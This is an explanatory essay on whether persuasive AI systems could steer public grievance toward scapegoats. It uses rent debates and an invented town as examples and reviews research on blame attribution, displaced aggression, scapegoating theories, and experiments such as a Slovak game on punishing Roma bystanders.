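# Could persuasive AI systems steer public grievance toward convenient targets?

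## What it means to steer grievance toward a target

Political messages often tell people whom to blame for what has gone wrong in their lives. A grievance is anger or resentment about a harm that people believe they have suffered unfairly, such as a rent they can no longer afford or a factory that closed. Blame attribution is the judgement about who caused the harm and who should answer for it. To steer a grievance is to change that judgement while the harm stays the same. Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write arguments and hold conversations. If they can steer grievances well, or cheaply, political groups could use them to turn public anger on people who did not cause the problem.

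A scapegoat is a person or group blamed for a harm it did not cause, or blamed far beyond its share. A convenient target is a group that is easy to blame because people dislike it, because it is weak or distant, or because blaming it helps whoever sends the message. The French theorist René Girard emphasized weakness. *The dirty politics of scapegoating*, published by CEPPA, a philosophy centre at the University of St Andrews, retells his account, in which a community can vent its frustrations without starting a spiral of violence because the victim cannot retaliate. But powerful targets can be convenient too. A local politician may risk little by accusing an investment company or a foreign government, even a very powerful one.

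Displaced aggression is harm that people do to a substitute target when they cannot or will not attack the source of their anger. A standard example is an employee who is humiliated by the boss and then shouts at their family. This requires no message or false belief, since the employee may know that the family is innocent. Political messages usually also influence what people believe, mainly through framing, which means presenting an issue so that some causes, culprits or remedies stand out more than others. Framing can mislead people even when every statement is true.

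### Creating, intensifying and moving anger

Steering grievance means moving existing anger from one target to another, as distinct from creating new anger or making existing anger stronger. In *Party Politics vs. Grievance Politics*, Flinders and Hinterleitner (2022) describe a style of politics that revolves around the "fueling, funneling, and flaming" of emotions such as fear and anger. Their term "funneling" is close to steering. The article is conceptual and takes its examples from Donald Trump and Boris Johnson, though Flinders and Hinterleitner hold that politicians of any orientation can practise grievance politics.

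A message can intensify a grievance, move it toward another target, or create it. Suppose a town's residents rate their anger about rents at 7 out of 10 on average, and 40% mainly blame the council while 20% mainly blame newcomers. If a message raises the anger to 9 and leaves the percentages unchanged, it has intensified the grievance. If the anger stays at 7 while blame on the council falls to 25% and blame on newcomers rises to 35%, the message has moved the grievance toward newcomers. If the anger had instead been 1 before the message and 7 after it, the message would have created most of the grievance.

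Real messages often do several of these things at once, which makes steering hard to measure. If researchers ask only how much people blame newcomers, they can't tell whether a message moved blame away from the council or added blame for newcomers while people resented the council as much as before. They have to ask about at least two targets and about overall anger. Even a proven shift in blame doesn't establish scapegoating, because a journalist who uncovers a price-fixing scheme also shifts blame, in that case to the people who deserve it.

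### Accusation and scapegoating

Accusation is an ordinary and necessary part of politics, since voters cannot punish a bad government without deciding that something is its fault. An accusation can be furious and self-serving and still be correct. The psychology paper *A dual-motive model of scapegoating* defines scapegoating as "attributing inordinate blame for a negative outcome" to a person or group. Whether blame is inordinate depends on how much the target contributed to the harm, if at all, and not on the accusation's tone or the target's popularity.

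American rents show how hard the test is to apply. Some people, mostly on the right, accuse unauthorised immigrants of driving rents up. Under President Trump, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) announced that "Biden's border crisis" accounted for 100 percent of rental price growth in states like California and New York. The underlying document, HUD's *Worst Case Housing Needs 2025 Report to Congress*, more mildly calls immigration "one key cause" of severe housing need. Its figure of six million people is the growth of the whole foreign-born population, including legal immigrants.

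Two Federal Reserve economists, Wilson and Zhou (2026), measured the effect of unauthorised immigration on rents in *The Impacts of Unauthorized Immigration on U.S. Labor and Housing Markets*. They compared metropolitan areas that received many unauthorised immigrant workers between March 2021 and March 2024 with areas that received few. Because migrants may choose places that are already booming, the economists predicted each area's inflow from where earlier migrants had settled. They found that an inflow equal to 1% of an area's initial employment raised rents by about 1.4%. On that estimate, unauthorised immigration explains roughly 20% of rent growth in the average area, weighted towards big cities, and under 9% in the median area. This is a preliminary working paper, and Wilson and Zhou found no significant effect when they used rents that tenants reported in a census survey, though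 they trust those data less. National estimates like these can't be used to refute a claim about two particular states, but they do make immigration a partial cause of rent growth nationally and a small one in most areas.

The accusation against corporate landlords has a longer history on the left. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How Washington's war on 'Wall Street landlords' could backfire on Gen Z*, quotes the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that private equity firms buy up family homes and then "raise the rents", and notes that Trump has used nearly the same language. Lichtenberg also cites a housing consultancy's estimate that companies with more than 350 single-family homes own 0.7% of all such homes. EconoFact's *Fact Check* reports that investors with more than 100 homes own 3% of single-family rentals nationwide, but 12.4% in the 20 metropolitan areas where they are most present.

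Companies that own few homes can still affect rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, note that earlier research on single-family rentals has mostly found that concentrated ownership leads to higher rents. They studied apartment buildings whose managers use shared software to set prices, and tested whether the rents better fitted a model in which landlords each maximise their own profit or one in which they maximise profit together. The joint model fitted better among users of the same software, and they estimate the extra cost at an average of $25 a month on about 4.2 million homes. The White House's *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) gives a much higher estimate of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, in the homes concerned. Doane, Froeb and colleagues put the best published estimate at roughly 1.5%, and point out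 that the Justice Department settled its case against RealPage, the main software company, without any judicial finding that the company broke antitrust law. Calder-Wang and Kim note that lawsuits by state attorneys general were still under way in February 2026.

Both accusations are partly true, but both can be greatly exaggerated. The Bulwark's opinion column *Everyone’s Favorite Slopulist Scapegoat* calls both immigrants and big business scapegoats. The word seems fair when an accusation makes one group the main reason housing is expensive. It would be unfair to someone who said only that landlords' software or a sudden inflow of people had added something to the rent.

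Even better data would not settle what or whom to blame for higher rents. Wilson and Zhou found no significant rise in building permits where the migrants arrived, and they conclude that rents rose because demand grew while the supply of homes was nearly fixed in the short run. With faster building, the same arrivals would have raised rents less. One person can therefore attribute the increase to the migrants and another to whatever held back construction, both citing the same estimate. Contributing to higher rents also does not necessarily mean being at fault. A family that rents a flat adds to demand but does nothing wrong, whereas most people would condemn landlords who secretly agree on prices, even if the effect were small.

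### The links in the claim

The claim that AI could steer grievance toward scapegoats is really a chain of smaller claims, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

1. A grievance exists.
2. A message can change whom people blame for it.
3. AI makes such messages more convincing, or cheaper to produce.
4. The messages reach people.
5. Their effect survives opposing messages.
6. Changed blame leads to action.

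In an invented town of 30,000 adults, the typical rent has risen in six years from $900 to $1,800 a month. Residents may blame landlords, planning rules, the council or newcomers. Nobody could know the exact share of each cause in a real town, but suppose that here planning rules account for $450 of the rise, landlords' pricing for $250, the council's sale of public housing for $100 and newcomers for $100.

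Tenants already have a real grievance, and a landlords' association wants them to blame someone else for it. The association publishes a message about how many flats newcomers have rented while local families wait. Every figure in the message is true, but it leaves out the planning rules and the landlords' own prices. If more readers then name newcomers as the main culprit, and fewer name landlords, blame has moved toward a group responsible for a ninth of the rent increase.

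The association could have done everything described so far with a leaflet. With a language model, it can order forty versions for forty kinds of tenant, or put up a chatbot that answers each tenant's objections. This might persuade a larger share of readers than the leaflet would. Or it might persuade no more of them, but cost a few dollars instead of a month of a copywriter's wages. A trial that compares an AI message with no message can't establish either advantage. Researchers need to compare the AI message with a human-written one to test the first, and compare their prices to test the second. If AI had neither advantage, steering would still be possible, as it was long before computers, but AI would have added nothing to it.

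The message's effect on the town also depends on how many people read it. Suppose it raises the share of readers who mainly blame newcomers by five percentage points. If 1,500 adults read it, that is 75 more people, or a quarter of one percent of the town. Experiments usually show the message to everyone in the treatment group, but people on social media may never see it.

The 75 also encounter other explanations. A tenants' union, which can use a language model too, publishes the landlords' profits, and a local newspaper lists the housing projects that planning rules have blocked. These competing frames, or opposed presentations of one issue that reach the same audience, may weaken or cancel the effect. They may also fail if people heard the newcomer story first or prefer it.

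People may not act on a changed opinion. Some of the 75 might vote for a candidate who promises to keep newcomers out of public housing, one might smash a newcomer's window, and the rest may only answer a survey differently. A small average change in opinion is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, but it does not rule out serious harm, because one violent person is enough to cause it. Tenants can lose too, since the planning rules and most of the rent increase stay in place while they argue about newcomers.

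### How to read an effect size

Most of the evidence on these links comes from experiments, and researchers report the results in a few standard units. Suppose a researcher recruits 400 adults from the town and randomly assigns half to read the message about newcomers and half to read a text about recycling. Everyone then rates how far newcomers are to blame for high rents, from 0 to 100. The average rating is 46 in the first group and 40 in the second. The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly assigned to receive a message and people who were not, so here it is 6 points. Because the groups were formed at random, they should differ systematically only in what they read. They can still differ by chance, and with 200 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the plausible range for the effect is about 1 to 11 points.

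A 6-point effect on a 100-point scale is hard to compare with a result from a study that used a 7-point scale. Researchers therefore divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the standardised effect size is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24. If the answers are also bell-shaped, the average reader of the message blames newcomers more than about 59% of the people who did not read it do. With no effect the figure would be 50%, so the two groups still overlap heavily.

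Other studies measure the share of people who blame a given target. If 20% of the recycling group and 25% of the message group name newcomers as the main culprit, the effect can be reported as 5 percentage points or as a 25% increase, since 5 is a quarter of 20. Both are correct, but the second sounds far more dramatic.

The rent dispute has produced a real case of this confusion. In July 2026 Trump claimed that Joe Biden had raised rents by "40 and 50%" by housing illegal immigrants. PolitiFact's *Trump exaggerates about how much illegal immigration raised rental housing prices* compared the claim with Wilson and Zhou's figures, which show that rents rose by 22.6% in the average metropolitan area and that unauthorised immigration accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. A campaigner can describe this as a 4.3% rise in rents or as 19% of the total increase, and will pick whichever suits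 the message, but both figures are far below 40%.

An average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed. The 6 points in the invented experiment could mean that every reader moved by 6, or that nine in ten did not move and the rest moved by 60. The second pattern would be more worrying for a question about public anger.

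## Theories of why anger moves to a substitute target

Theories of scapegoating disagree about whether the hostility or the accusation comes first. In the oldest theories, frustrated people attack whoever is within reach and justify it afterwards. Later psychologists emphasized the accusation more, and economists have asked who gains by making it. The order determines how much a political message must do to turn people against a target.

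### Frustration and displacement

In 1939 five Yale researchers, John Dollard, Leonard Doob, Neal Miller, O. H. Mowrer and Robert Sears, published the book *Frustration and Aggression*. They defined frustration as interference with something that a person or group is trying to do. They proposed that aggression always presupposes frustration, and that frustration "always leads to some form of aggression". According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, the theory also holds that aggression can be displaced onto innocent and relatively powerless groups, and that this relieves the attackers' tension.

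The Yale group soon withdrew half of the claim. In *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, Miller, Sears and colleagues (1941) still held, as a working hypothesis, that aggression presupposes frustration. But they wrote that frustration produces urges toward several kinds of response, only one of which is aggression, and that people act on the strongest. A tenant whose rent has doubled may want to move, to bargain, or to shout at the landlord's agent. If the urge to move is strongest and the tenant finds a cheaper flat, the frustration ends without any shouting. If the search fails, that urge weakens and the tenant acts on the next strongest. Long frustration therefore makes aggression more likely, because the peaceful responses fail one after another. Miller and colleagues thought too little was known to say whether aggression always follows eventually.

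Fear of punishment can hold back aggression, especially open attacks, which are the most likely to bring punishment. The urge to attack may remain, and Miller and colleagues suggested two ways to detect it. A researcher can reduce the fear of punishment and see whether people then attack, or add a new frustration that is too small to provoke an attack by itself. If people attack after the small frustration, it must have added to an urge they already had. A political message could do either, by suggesting that nobody will punish attacks on a certain group or by adding a minor provocation to an old grievance.

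Leonard Berkowitz revised the theory again in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), where he argued that frustrations create aggressive inclinations to the degree that they make people feel bad. This can happen even when the frustration is neither arbitrary nor aimed at them personally, but how people interpret an event also affects how unpleasant it is. A rent increase may feel worse to a tenant who has just read that somebody profited from it. On this account, a message can intensify anger by changing what people think happened to them, without determining whom they will attack.

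The claim that aggression brings relief has not held up well. According to Simply Psychology's *Scapegoat Theory In Psychology*, researchers found that expressing aggression tends to make later aggression more likely. If that holds for groups too, a campaign against a scapegoat would not use up a town's anger, contrary to what both the 1939 theory and Girard's account of communal venting suggest.

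### Why one group and not another

Psychologists soon used displacement to explain prejudice. Bilewicz and Krzeminski (2010) describe the classic version in *Anti-Semitism in Poland and Ukraine* and associate it with the American psychologist Gordon Allport. Frustration generates aggression, people displace it onto relatively weak minorities, and they then justify their hostility with stereotypes. On this account, the stereotypes come after the hostility, so a message would need to do little more than name a target and offer a justification.

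According to the psychology paper *A dual-motive model of scapegoating*, Allport was interested in the goat that carried the sins of the ancient Israelites into the desert. He also thought people could rid themselves of guilt and feelings of inferiority by seeing others as immoral or dangerous. The fault they saw in others didn't have to resemble the one they feared in themselves, so a person ashamed of sexual impulses might accuse a minority of greed. Later research gave this idea little support.

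The main objection to displacement, which Zawadzki raised in 1948, is that it does not predict which group people will choose. Most societies contain many weak groups, and weakness and availability alone do not explain why angry tenants in the invented town would turn on newcomers rather than students or pensioners. Allport himself conceded that frustration does not always produce aggression and that people do not always displace it. In 1955 Stagner and Congdon reported that making people fail at a task did not change their attitudes toward minorities. That was a fairly weak test, because failing a task is much less upsetting than losing a home, and the study measured attitudes rather than the harmful acts measured in experiments on displaced aggression.

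The psychologist Peter Glick first proposed his ideological model in *Sacrificial lambs dressed in wolves' clothing* (2002). In this model, many people suffer the same hardship and want to know why. Some find the explanation in an ideology that blames a particular group, and their commitment to that ideology grows as times get worse. The ideology also presents punishing or removing the group as the remedy.

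Which group people blame depends on stereotypes about its warmth (whether it seems well-intentioned) and competence (whether it seems capable). A believable culprit for an economic collapse has to seem capable of causing one and cold enough to want to. Glick calls the prejudice against such groups envious prejudice, and its typical targets are successful minorities. The Nazis, for example, cited the success of some Jews in banking, industry and the press as evidence of a conspiracy. On this account, a group that most people pity makes a poor scapegoat because it seems incapable of ruining the country.

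A group can be weak and still look powerful, so Glick's model is compatible with the older view that scapegoats are weak. Such a group is safe to attack because it is weak, and accusations against it are believable because it looks powerful. The title of Glick's chapter describes this combination as lambs in wolves' clothing. Much of a message that follows his model would therefore exaggerate the target's influence and bad intentions.

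Bilewicz and Krzeminski tested the model with representative surveys of 1,098 people in Poland and 1,000 in Ukraine, from 2002 and 2003. They asked whether the economic situation of the respondent's family and country had got worse, whether Jews controlled politics, the economy and the media, and whether Jews should be allowed to buy land and companies. In Poland, people who reported more hardship believed more strongly in Jewish control and were more willing to discriminate. The belief accounted statistically for about 30% of the link between hardship and discrimination. In Ukraine, hardship also went with willingness to discriminate but had almost no connection with belief in Jewish control, so the model fits the Polish data partly and the Ukrainian data badly. Even the Polish result can't show that hardship created the belief, since a crisis may give people an excuse to voice an old prejudice.

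A more recent study suggests that apparent power matters more than success. *New psychological model explains why antisemitism emerges* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Britt Hadar and colleagues surveyed 1,765 adults in six countries. People who thought Jews had too much power were more likely to see them as a threat, and those who saw a threat held more antisemitic attitudes. This pattern held for people who favour social hierarchies, who saw a threat to their own group's position, and for people who oppose them, who saw a threat to equality. Answers to the same questions explained much less of the prejudice against Asian people. Respondents thought Asians were less powerful and less malicious than Jews, although both groups have a reputation for success. This study is also correlational, and the pattern for opponents of hierarchy appeared only in the United States and Australia.

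### Guilt and the need for control

The displacement and ideology theories offer only anger or puzzlement as reasons for wanting to blame someone else. The dual-motive model adds two more. Blaming another party can reduce guilt in people who suspect they helped cause a harm. It can also restore a sense of control when a harm has no clear cause, because people can understand and oppose a culprit in a way they can't with chance. In both cases the culprit has to be viable, meaning it looks capable of having caused the harm.

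Rothschild, Landau and two colleagues tested this on 114 people at an American university. One group rated how well seven environmentally harmful habits, such as driving when they could have walked, described them. A second group read that environmental destruction came from "unknown sources" and rated how much control they had over things like tornadoes and droughts. A comparison group answered harmless questions about their personality. Everyone then rated how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment for environmental damage, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 3.94 in the comparison group, 4.53 among people reminded of their own habits and 4.66 among those told that the causes were unknown. The increases over the comparison group are roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, which is large, but each group had only about 30 to 45 people. Guilt statistically accounted for part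 of the increase among people reminded of their habits, and a reduced sense of control accounted for part of it among those told that the causes were unknown.

Oil companies do contribute to environmental damage, so the higher ratings were not necessarily unfair, but the participants had learned nothing new about oil companies. However, the comparison group had not read about environmental damage, so a mere reminder of it might have raised the ratings. In a second experiment, everyone therefore read about climate change, and only the stated cause varied. A short writing task that let people affirm their moral worth weakened the effect of guilt, and one that let them affirm their control over their lives weakened the effect of an unknown cause.

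A third experiment gave some people the chance to blame oil companies for climate change and others the chance to blame the Amish, a religious community that few people would think capable of causing it. The results again supported the model. Blaming oil companies relieved people's guilt and made them less willing to reduce their own impact on the environment. People who could blame the companies for a harm whose cause was unknown felt more in control afterwards.

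The model implies that different messages will suit different audiences. Homeowners who have fought every new building project may welcome a story that blames newcomers for high rents, because it clears them of blame. Tenants who have no idea why their rent doubled may welcome the same story because it gives them something to oppose. But the first experiment did not separate not knowing the cause from lacking control. Kofta, Soral and Bilewicz did so in *What breeds conspiracy antisemitism?* and found that belief in a Jewish conspiracy rose with a lack of control over politics, but not with uncertainty. If they are right, telling tenants that they are powerless would make them more receptive to an accusation than telling them that the housing market is hard to understand.

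### Who supplies the stories

These psychological theories mostly take the accusation as given. In *The Political Economy of Hatred* (2005), the economist Edward Glaeser asks when a politician would choose to spread such an accusation. He treats hatred as a kind of market, in which politicians supply stories about a group's crimes and voters decide whether to accept or check them.

A politician gains from accusing a group when a rival's policies would help that group. Voters who fear the group want it to have fewer resources, so they turn against the rival. Politicians who favour redistribution therefore have a reason to vilify rich minorities, and those who oppose it have a reason to vilify poor ones. In the model, only voters with middle incomes change sides, because the very rich and the very poor have too much at stake in the tax rate to switch. The accusation also loses fewer votes if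 the group has few voters, which makes foreigners particularly convenient targets.

Glaeser assumes that voters are rational but have little reason to find out the truth. Suppose they think that 10 groups in 100 are dangerous, and that politicians would invent a warning about one in five of the harmless ones. That makes 10 true warnings and 18 false ones. A voter who hears a warning should then think it has a 10 in 28 chance, or 36%, of being true, which may be enough to make avoiding the group seem wise. There is a 64% chance that checking would spare the voter the trouble of avoiding harmless people, so checking is worthwhile only if it is less than 64% as much trouble as avoiding them. The prospect of voting more wisely adds no incentive to check, because a single vote almost never decides an election.

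Glaeser's model predicts that hatred increases when stories become easier to spread, even though voters grow more sceptical, and decreases when stories become easier to check. He therefore concludes that better information technology has an ambiguous effect. A language model can make both easier, since it can write the accusation and answer a reader who asks whether it is true. However, the theory is about fear of a dangerous group, not blame for a past harm, so it applies more directly to the claim that newcomers are criminals than to the claim that they raised the rent.

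*False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2024) examines how people assign blame for outcomes. In its model, a story is a claim about what causes a public outcome. People judge the story by how often the supposed cause and the outcome have occurred together, and they treat that correlation as causation.

The two-party version can be applied to the invented town. The council can allow new building (policy *g*) or block it (policy *b*). Rents stay affordable with probability *q* if it allows building and never do if it blocks it. Let *f*(*i*, *a*) be how much the supporters of party *i* like policy *a* for its own sake, apart from its effect on rents. The support that a party can mobilise is the chance of affordable rents that its story implies, multiplied by *f*. Three combinations of party, policy and story can survive:

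| Story | Party in power | Policy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building keeps rents down | 1 | allow | *q* × *f*(1, *g*) |
| Rents depend on outside forces | 2 | block | *q* × Pr(*g*) × *f*(2, *b*) |
| Rents are fine when party 2 is out of power | 1 | block | *q* × Pr(*g* given party 1 in power) × *f*(1, *b*) |

Pr(*g*) is the share of the time that the council has allowed building. Only the story in the top row is true. The other two are credible because the council has sometimes allowed building, and they lose credibility if it blocks building too often. The frequencies therefore settle, over the long run, where all three combinations produce equal support.

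An early version of the paper by Eliaz and colleagues uses the values *f*(2, *b*) = 3, *f*(1, *b*) = 2 and *f*(1, *g*) = 1, so blocking is inherently more popular than allowing building. The true story produces support of *q*. The story about outside forces produces 3*q* × Pr(*g*), which equals *q* only if the council allows building a third of the time. The story about party 2 produces 2*q* × Pr(*g* given party 1 in power), which equals *q* only if party 1 allows building during half of its time in power. Each combination of party and policy therefore prevails a third of the time. If *q* is 0.9, rents are affordable 30% of the time. If people believed only the true story, party 1 would always govern and allow building, and rents would be affordable 90% of the time.

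Party 1's accusation is also statistically accurate, since rents are affordable during 45% of its time in power and never when party 2 governs. Fact-checking the numbers would therefore not expose the error. The accusation is misleading because party 1 credits party 2's absence for affordable rents that came from building, while blocking building just as party 2 does.

When there are more than two groups, the surviving false stories identify groups to keep out of power. Eliaz and colleagues argue that a coalition loses a group's support by excluding it, but gains a more convincing story if things have gone better in the group's absence. Exclusion is therefore worthwhile only if the group's support is small enough to give up, which is close to what makes a target convenient. The excluded group may even favour the same policy as the coalition that blames it. As politics splits into more groups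 with their own parties, there are more potential scapegoats, and false stories can crowd out the true one further.

The model is purely theoretical and assumes that policy is the only real cause of the outcome. It works best for groups that people can observe moving in and out of government. Newcomers who have never governed the town don't fit it well, though the same logic could apply to a correlation between their arrival and rising rents. Most importantly for AI, the model doesn't account for eloquence. In it, a story persuades people because it matches the historical record, so a better writer could make it more persuasive only by finding a more striking correlation.

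Some stories protect a politician by discrediting likely critics. Szeidl and Szucs (2024), in *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities*, model a politician who persuades voters that the intellectual elite is conspiring against politicians whose ideology it dislikes. Voters who believe this treat the elite's criticism as a reason to support the politician. A scapegoat story of this kind would be hard to counter, at least with messages from the people it accuses.

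### Whether a message must explain or only point

If angry people will attack any available target, a message only has to name one. A slogan or a photograph would work about as well as a careful argument, and a language model would add little except more messages. If people instead need a story they can believe, the message would have to show how the target could have caused the harm, fit what readers have seen and hold up against their objections. Language models might be good at this, especially in conversation, where they can find out what a particular reader doubts.

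Alicke (2000) takes a plausible middle position in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, arguing that people react to a harmful event with spontaneous approval or dislike, and that these reactions encourage them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. Someone who already dislikes newcomers might then need only a weak argument to blame them, while someone without such feelings would need better evidence.

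An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving angry people one of three messages: a bare accusation, the accusation with a weak argument, or the accusation with a strong one. If simple displacement is right, all three should shift blame about equally. If people need a believable story, the strong argument should shift it most. If Alicke is right, the weak argument should work nearly as well as the strong one on people who already dislike the target, but noticeably less well on everyone else. The experiment would need both disliked and neutral targets, because testing only an unpopular group could make a weak argument look powerful.

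## Laboratory experiments on punishing people who did no harm

Researchers can test simple displacement by making people angry and then giving them a chance to punish an innocent person. Lagios, Restubog and colleagues, in *Disrupting the Chain of Displaced Aggression*, date the first empirical article on the subject to 1948. Most experiments since then have come from psychology laboratories, but the one closest to politics is a game that economists ran in Slovakia, which was played for real money and involved an actual minority group.

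### The typical experiment

A researcher provokes some participants, for example by insulting them or making them work in loud noise, and treats the others neutrally. Neither group can retaliate against the source of the provocation. Everyone can then harm somebody who had no part in it, perhaps by choosing the strength of an electric shock or a blast of noise. If the provoked participants do more harm than the others, the difference is displaced aggression.

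*Displaced aggression is alive and well* (Marcus-Newhall, Pedersen, Carlson and Miller, 2000) combined the results of such experiments and found that provocation increased the harm participants did by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues, 2005) gives the figure as 0.55 and calls it moderate. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the average provoked participant did more harm than about 71% of the unprovoked ones. The effect was larger when the participant and the target met in unpleasant circumstances, and when the target resembled the provoker. It was smaller when the provocation was more intense.

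That last result is surprising, because more anger should produce more aggression. One explanation is a contrast effect, in which an ordinary stranger seems pleasant after a vicious insult. But Reijntjes, Kamphuis and colleagues (2013), in *Too Calloused to Care*, found the opposite pattern among 175 Dutch boys with an average age of 13. The boys believed that others their age were judging their profiles in an online contest. Some read harsh comments, some read mild ones, and a control group read none. All the boys could then take money from boys who had judged nobody, and half of those who had read comments could also take money from the judges.

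Boys who had read harsh comments and could not reach the judges took an average of €2.22 from the innocent boys. The other groups averaged between €0.79 and €1.11, and the control group averaged €0.86. The increase after harsh comments appeared only in boys whose callousness scores were near or above average. This experiment varied the intensity of the provocation at random, whereas the experiments in the meta-analysis also differed in many other ways. It therefore isolates the effect of intensity better, although it covers only one group of boys in one country.

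The boys who could punish the judges took no more from innocent boys than the control group did. If the same holds for political grievances, tenants who can vote out a council that raised their rents should feel less urge to punish newcomers. The urge would be strongest where people can't act against the real cause, such as a distant investor or a decision from thirty years ago.

Researchers also disagree about whether people attack a target merely because it resembles the provoker. *Blame the Player, Not the Game?* (2025) reports recent doubts that they do, since aggression carries a high risk of breaking social norms. For scapegoating, it matters more whether people spare targets who are like themselves, and the meta-analysis found no clear evidence that they do. Pedersen, Bushman and colleagues (2008), in *Kicking the (Barking) Dog Effect*, suggest that extra hostility toward dissimilar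 targets may have gone unnoticed in the older experiments, because the target who differed from the student was often the experimenter, and people tend to hold back from attacking someone of higher status.

An experiment with targets of equal status did find a difference. Reijntjes, Thomaes and colleagues (2013), in *Youths’ displaced aggression against in- and out-group peers*, put 137 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 through a similar fake contest with Dutch judges. The children could then take money from two Dutch and two Moroccan children who had played no part in the contest. After negative comments, they took €1.57 from the Moroccan pair and €1.28 from the Dutch pair, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. After neutral comments, they took €0.56 and €0.68 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Children with more negative attitudes toward Moroccans took more from both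 pairs, so prejudice did not explain the result.

### When the target does something slightly annoying

In everyday life the target has often done something mildly irritating. For example, a humiliated employee comes home and kicks the dog because it barked. Psychologists call it triggered displaced aggression when a small annoyance (the trigger) draws a much stronger response from someone who was already provoked than from someone who wasn't.

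Pedersen, Gonzales and Miller (2000), in *The moderating effect of trivial triggering provocation on displaced aggression*, demonstrated this in two experiments. In one, an experimenter told some of the students that they had done so badly on a word puzzle that repeating it would waste his time. The students later watched a research assistant read out trivia questions, either competently or with mistakes such as calling Leonardo da Vinci "Leon Divinsky", and then rated the assistant for a paid job. Poor ratings counted as aggression because they could cost the assistant the job. The mistakes greatly increased aggression among the insulted students but made no difference among the others, so the assistant's clumsiness alone does not explain the poor ratings.

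Pedersen and colleagues then asked whether it matters who commits the small offence, and one of their experiments used a political disagreement. Each of 320 students wrote a short essay on abortion and read one by a partner who agreed or disagreed with the student. The partner was secretly working for the researchers. Half of the students then worked on hard word puzzles while loud Stravinsky played and the experimenter scolded them through an intercom. Next, the partner gave a lukewarm or slightly disappointing review of each student's work, and the student set the volume and length of noise blasts for the partner.

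Among students whom the experimenter had scolded, the disappointing review increased aggression by 0.88 standard deviations if the partner disagreed with them about abortion, but by only 0.19, indistinguishable from zero, if the partner agreed. The partner's opinion made no such difference among students who had not been scolded. So the scolded students took out their anger at the experimenter on a political opponent who had barely offended them, but not on an ally who had done the same. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 96 students, which replaced the disagreement with a meaningless label for each person's supposed type of imagination and measured aggression by time in painfully cold water.

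Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression*, ran similar experiments with Chinese students. In the first, 85 students received either an insulting or a neutral verdict on their work from one assistant, and then harsh or mild criticism from a second assistant. They decided how large a reward the second assistant should get, and a smaller reward counted as more aggression on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

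| First assistant | Second assistant mild | Second assistant harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.19 | 2.38 |
| Insulting | 2.00 | 4.20 |

The harsh criticism added 0.19 points for students who had not been insulted and 2.20 for those who had. The insult alone added nothing. In this experiment, anger did not spill over onto an assistant who had given no offence, which fits poorly with the meta-analysis. But with only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest spillover.

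In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues divided 82 students into two groups, supposedly by which of two painters they preferred. All the students were then insulted. Harsh criticism from a member of the other group raised aggression from 2.24 to 4.68. The same criticism from a member of the student's own group raised it only from 2.14 to 2.61, which may be due to chance. The averages are clear, although the article's abstract and conclusion describe this result backwards.

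Both experiments also measured how hostile the students thought the second assistant had meant to be. The angrier they were, the more hostility they saw in the harsh criticism, and this perceived hostility statistically accounted for the link between anger and aggression. Political messages might work similarly. If a story reports a small offence, such as a newcomer jumping a housing queue, a reader who is already angry about the rent may see contempt in it. But the participants suffered the annoyance themselves, so the experiments are weak evidence about offences that people only read about.

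Timing is another difference. According to Bushman and colleagues, the gap between the provocation and the chance to harm someone rarely exceeds 10 minutes in these experiments, and anger usually fades within that time unless people keep thinking about it. To test the effect of such rumination, the researchers insulted students, then had some write for 25 minutes about themselves, on topics such as why people treat them as they do, while others wrote about neutral topics such as the layout of the local post office. Those who wrote about themselves were more aggressive toward a fumbling assistant afterwards, and a later experiment found a similar effect over eight hours. People can resent a rent increase for years, so rumination is probably a better model of political grievance than a fresh insult. A campaign that keeps reminding people of a grievance might prepare them to overreact to a minor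 offence, even if it never names a culprit.

The 25-minute experiment had only 42 participants in six groups, or about seven in each. Two groups of that size have to differ by more than a full standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. Small experiments therefore tend to miss real effects of ordinary size and to exaggerate those they do detect. If researchers publish only the experiments that find an effect, an average over many small experiments will be too high, and this may be true of the +0.54.

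### The Punishing the Scapegoat Game

Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities*, ran a larger experiment that made it clearer who did what. It took place from May to September 2017 in eastern Slovakia, where Roma people make up about 15% of the population and mostly live apart from the majority. An earlier version of the paper, *Shifting Punishment on Minorities* (2021), cites a European survey in which 38% of Slovaks said they would be uncomfortable with a Roma neighbour.

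The game has four roles:

- The victim earns €8 for a work assignment.
- The wrongdoer also earns €8 and can then destroy €0, €2, €4, €6 or €8 of the victim's pay, without gaining anything.
- The scapegoat earns €8 and does nothing else.
- The punisher learns what the wrongdoer did and can destroy part of the scapegoat's pay.

The participants never saw these names; the instructions called the first three people A, B and C. The instructions also made clear to the punisher that only the wrongdoer could have hurt the victim. The losses were real, because Bauer and colleagues had previously paid other people for tedious work and let some of them destroy the earnings of others. The punisher received €9 and paid 10 cents for every euro destroyed, so punishing the scapegoat brought no profit. Nobody could take revenge, since the players were anonymous and came from different places.

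Punishers saw three sets of 20 photographs of young men and knew that one man from each set was in their game. This showed them each player's ethnicity but not his identity. The victim always belonged to the punisher's own ethnic group. Bauer and colleagues randomly varied whether the scapegoat was Roma or from the Slovak majority, and separately did the same for the wrongdoer. Each punisher decided in advance how much to destroy for each of the five possible losses.

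Of the 337 punishers from the majority, all students, 23% took something from a scapegoat. For every additional euro that the victim lost because of the wrongdoer, punishers destroyed an average of €0.08 more of the scapegoat's money if he was from the majority and €0.16 more if he was Roma. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

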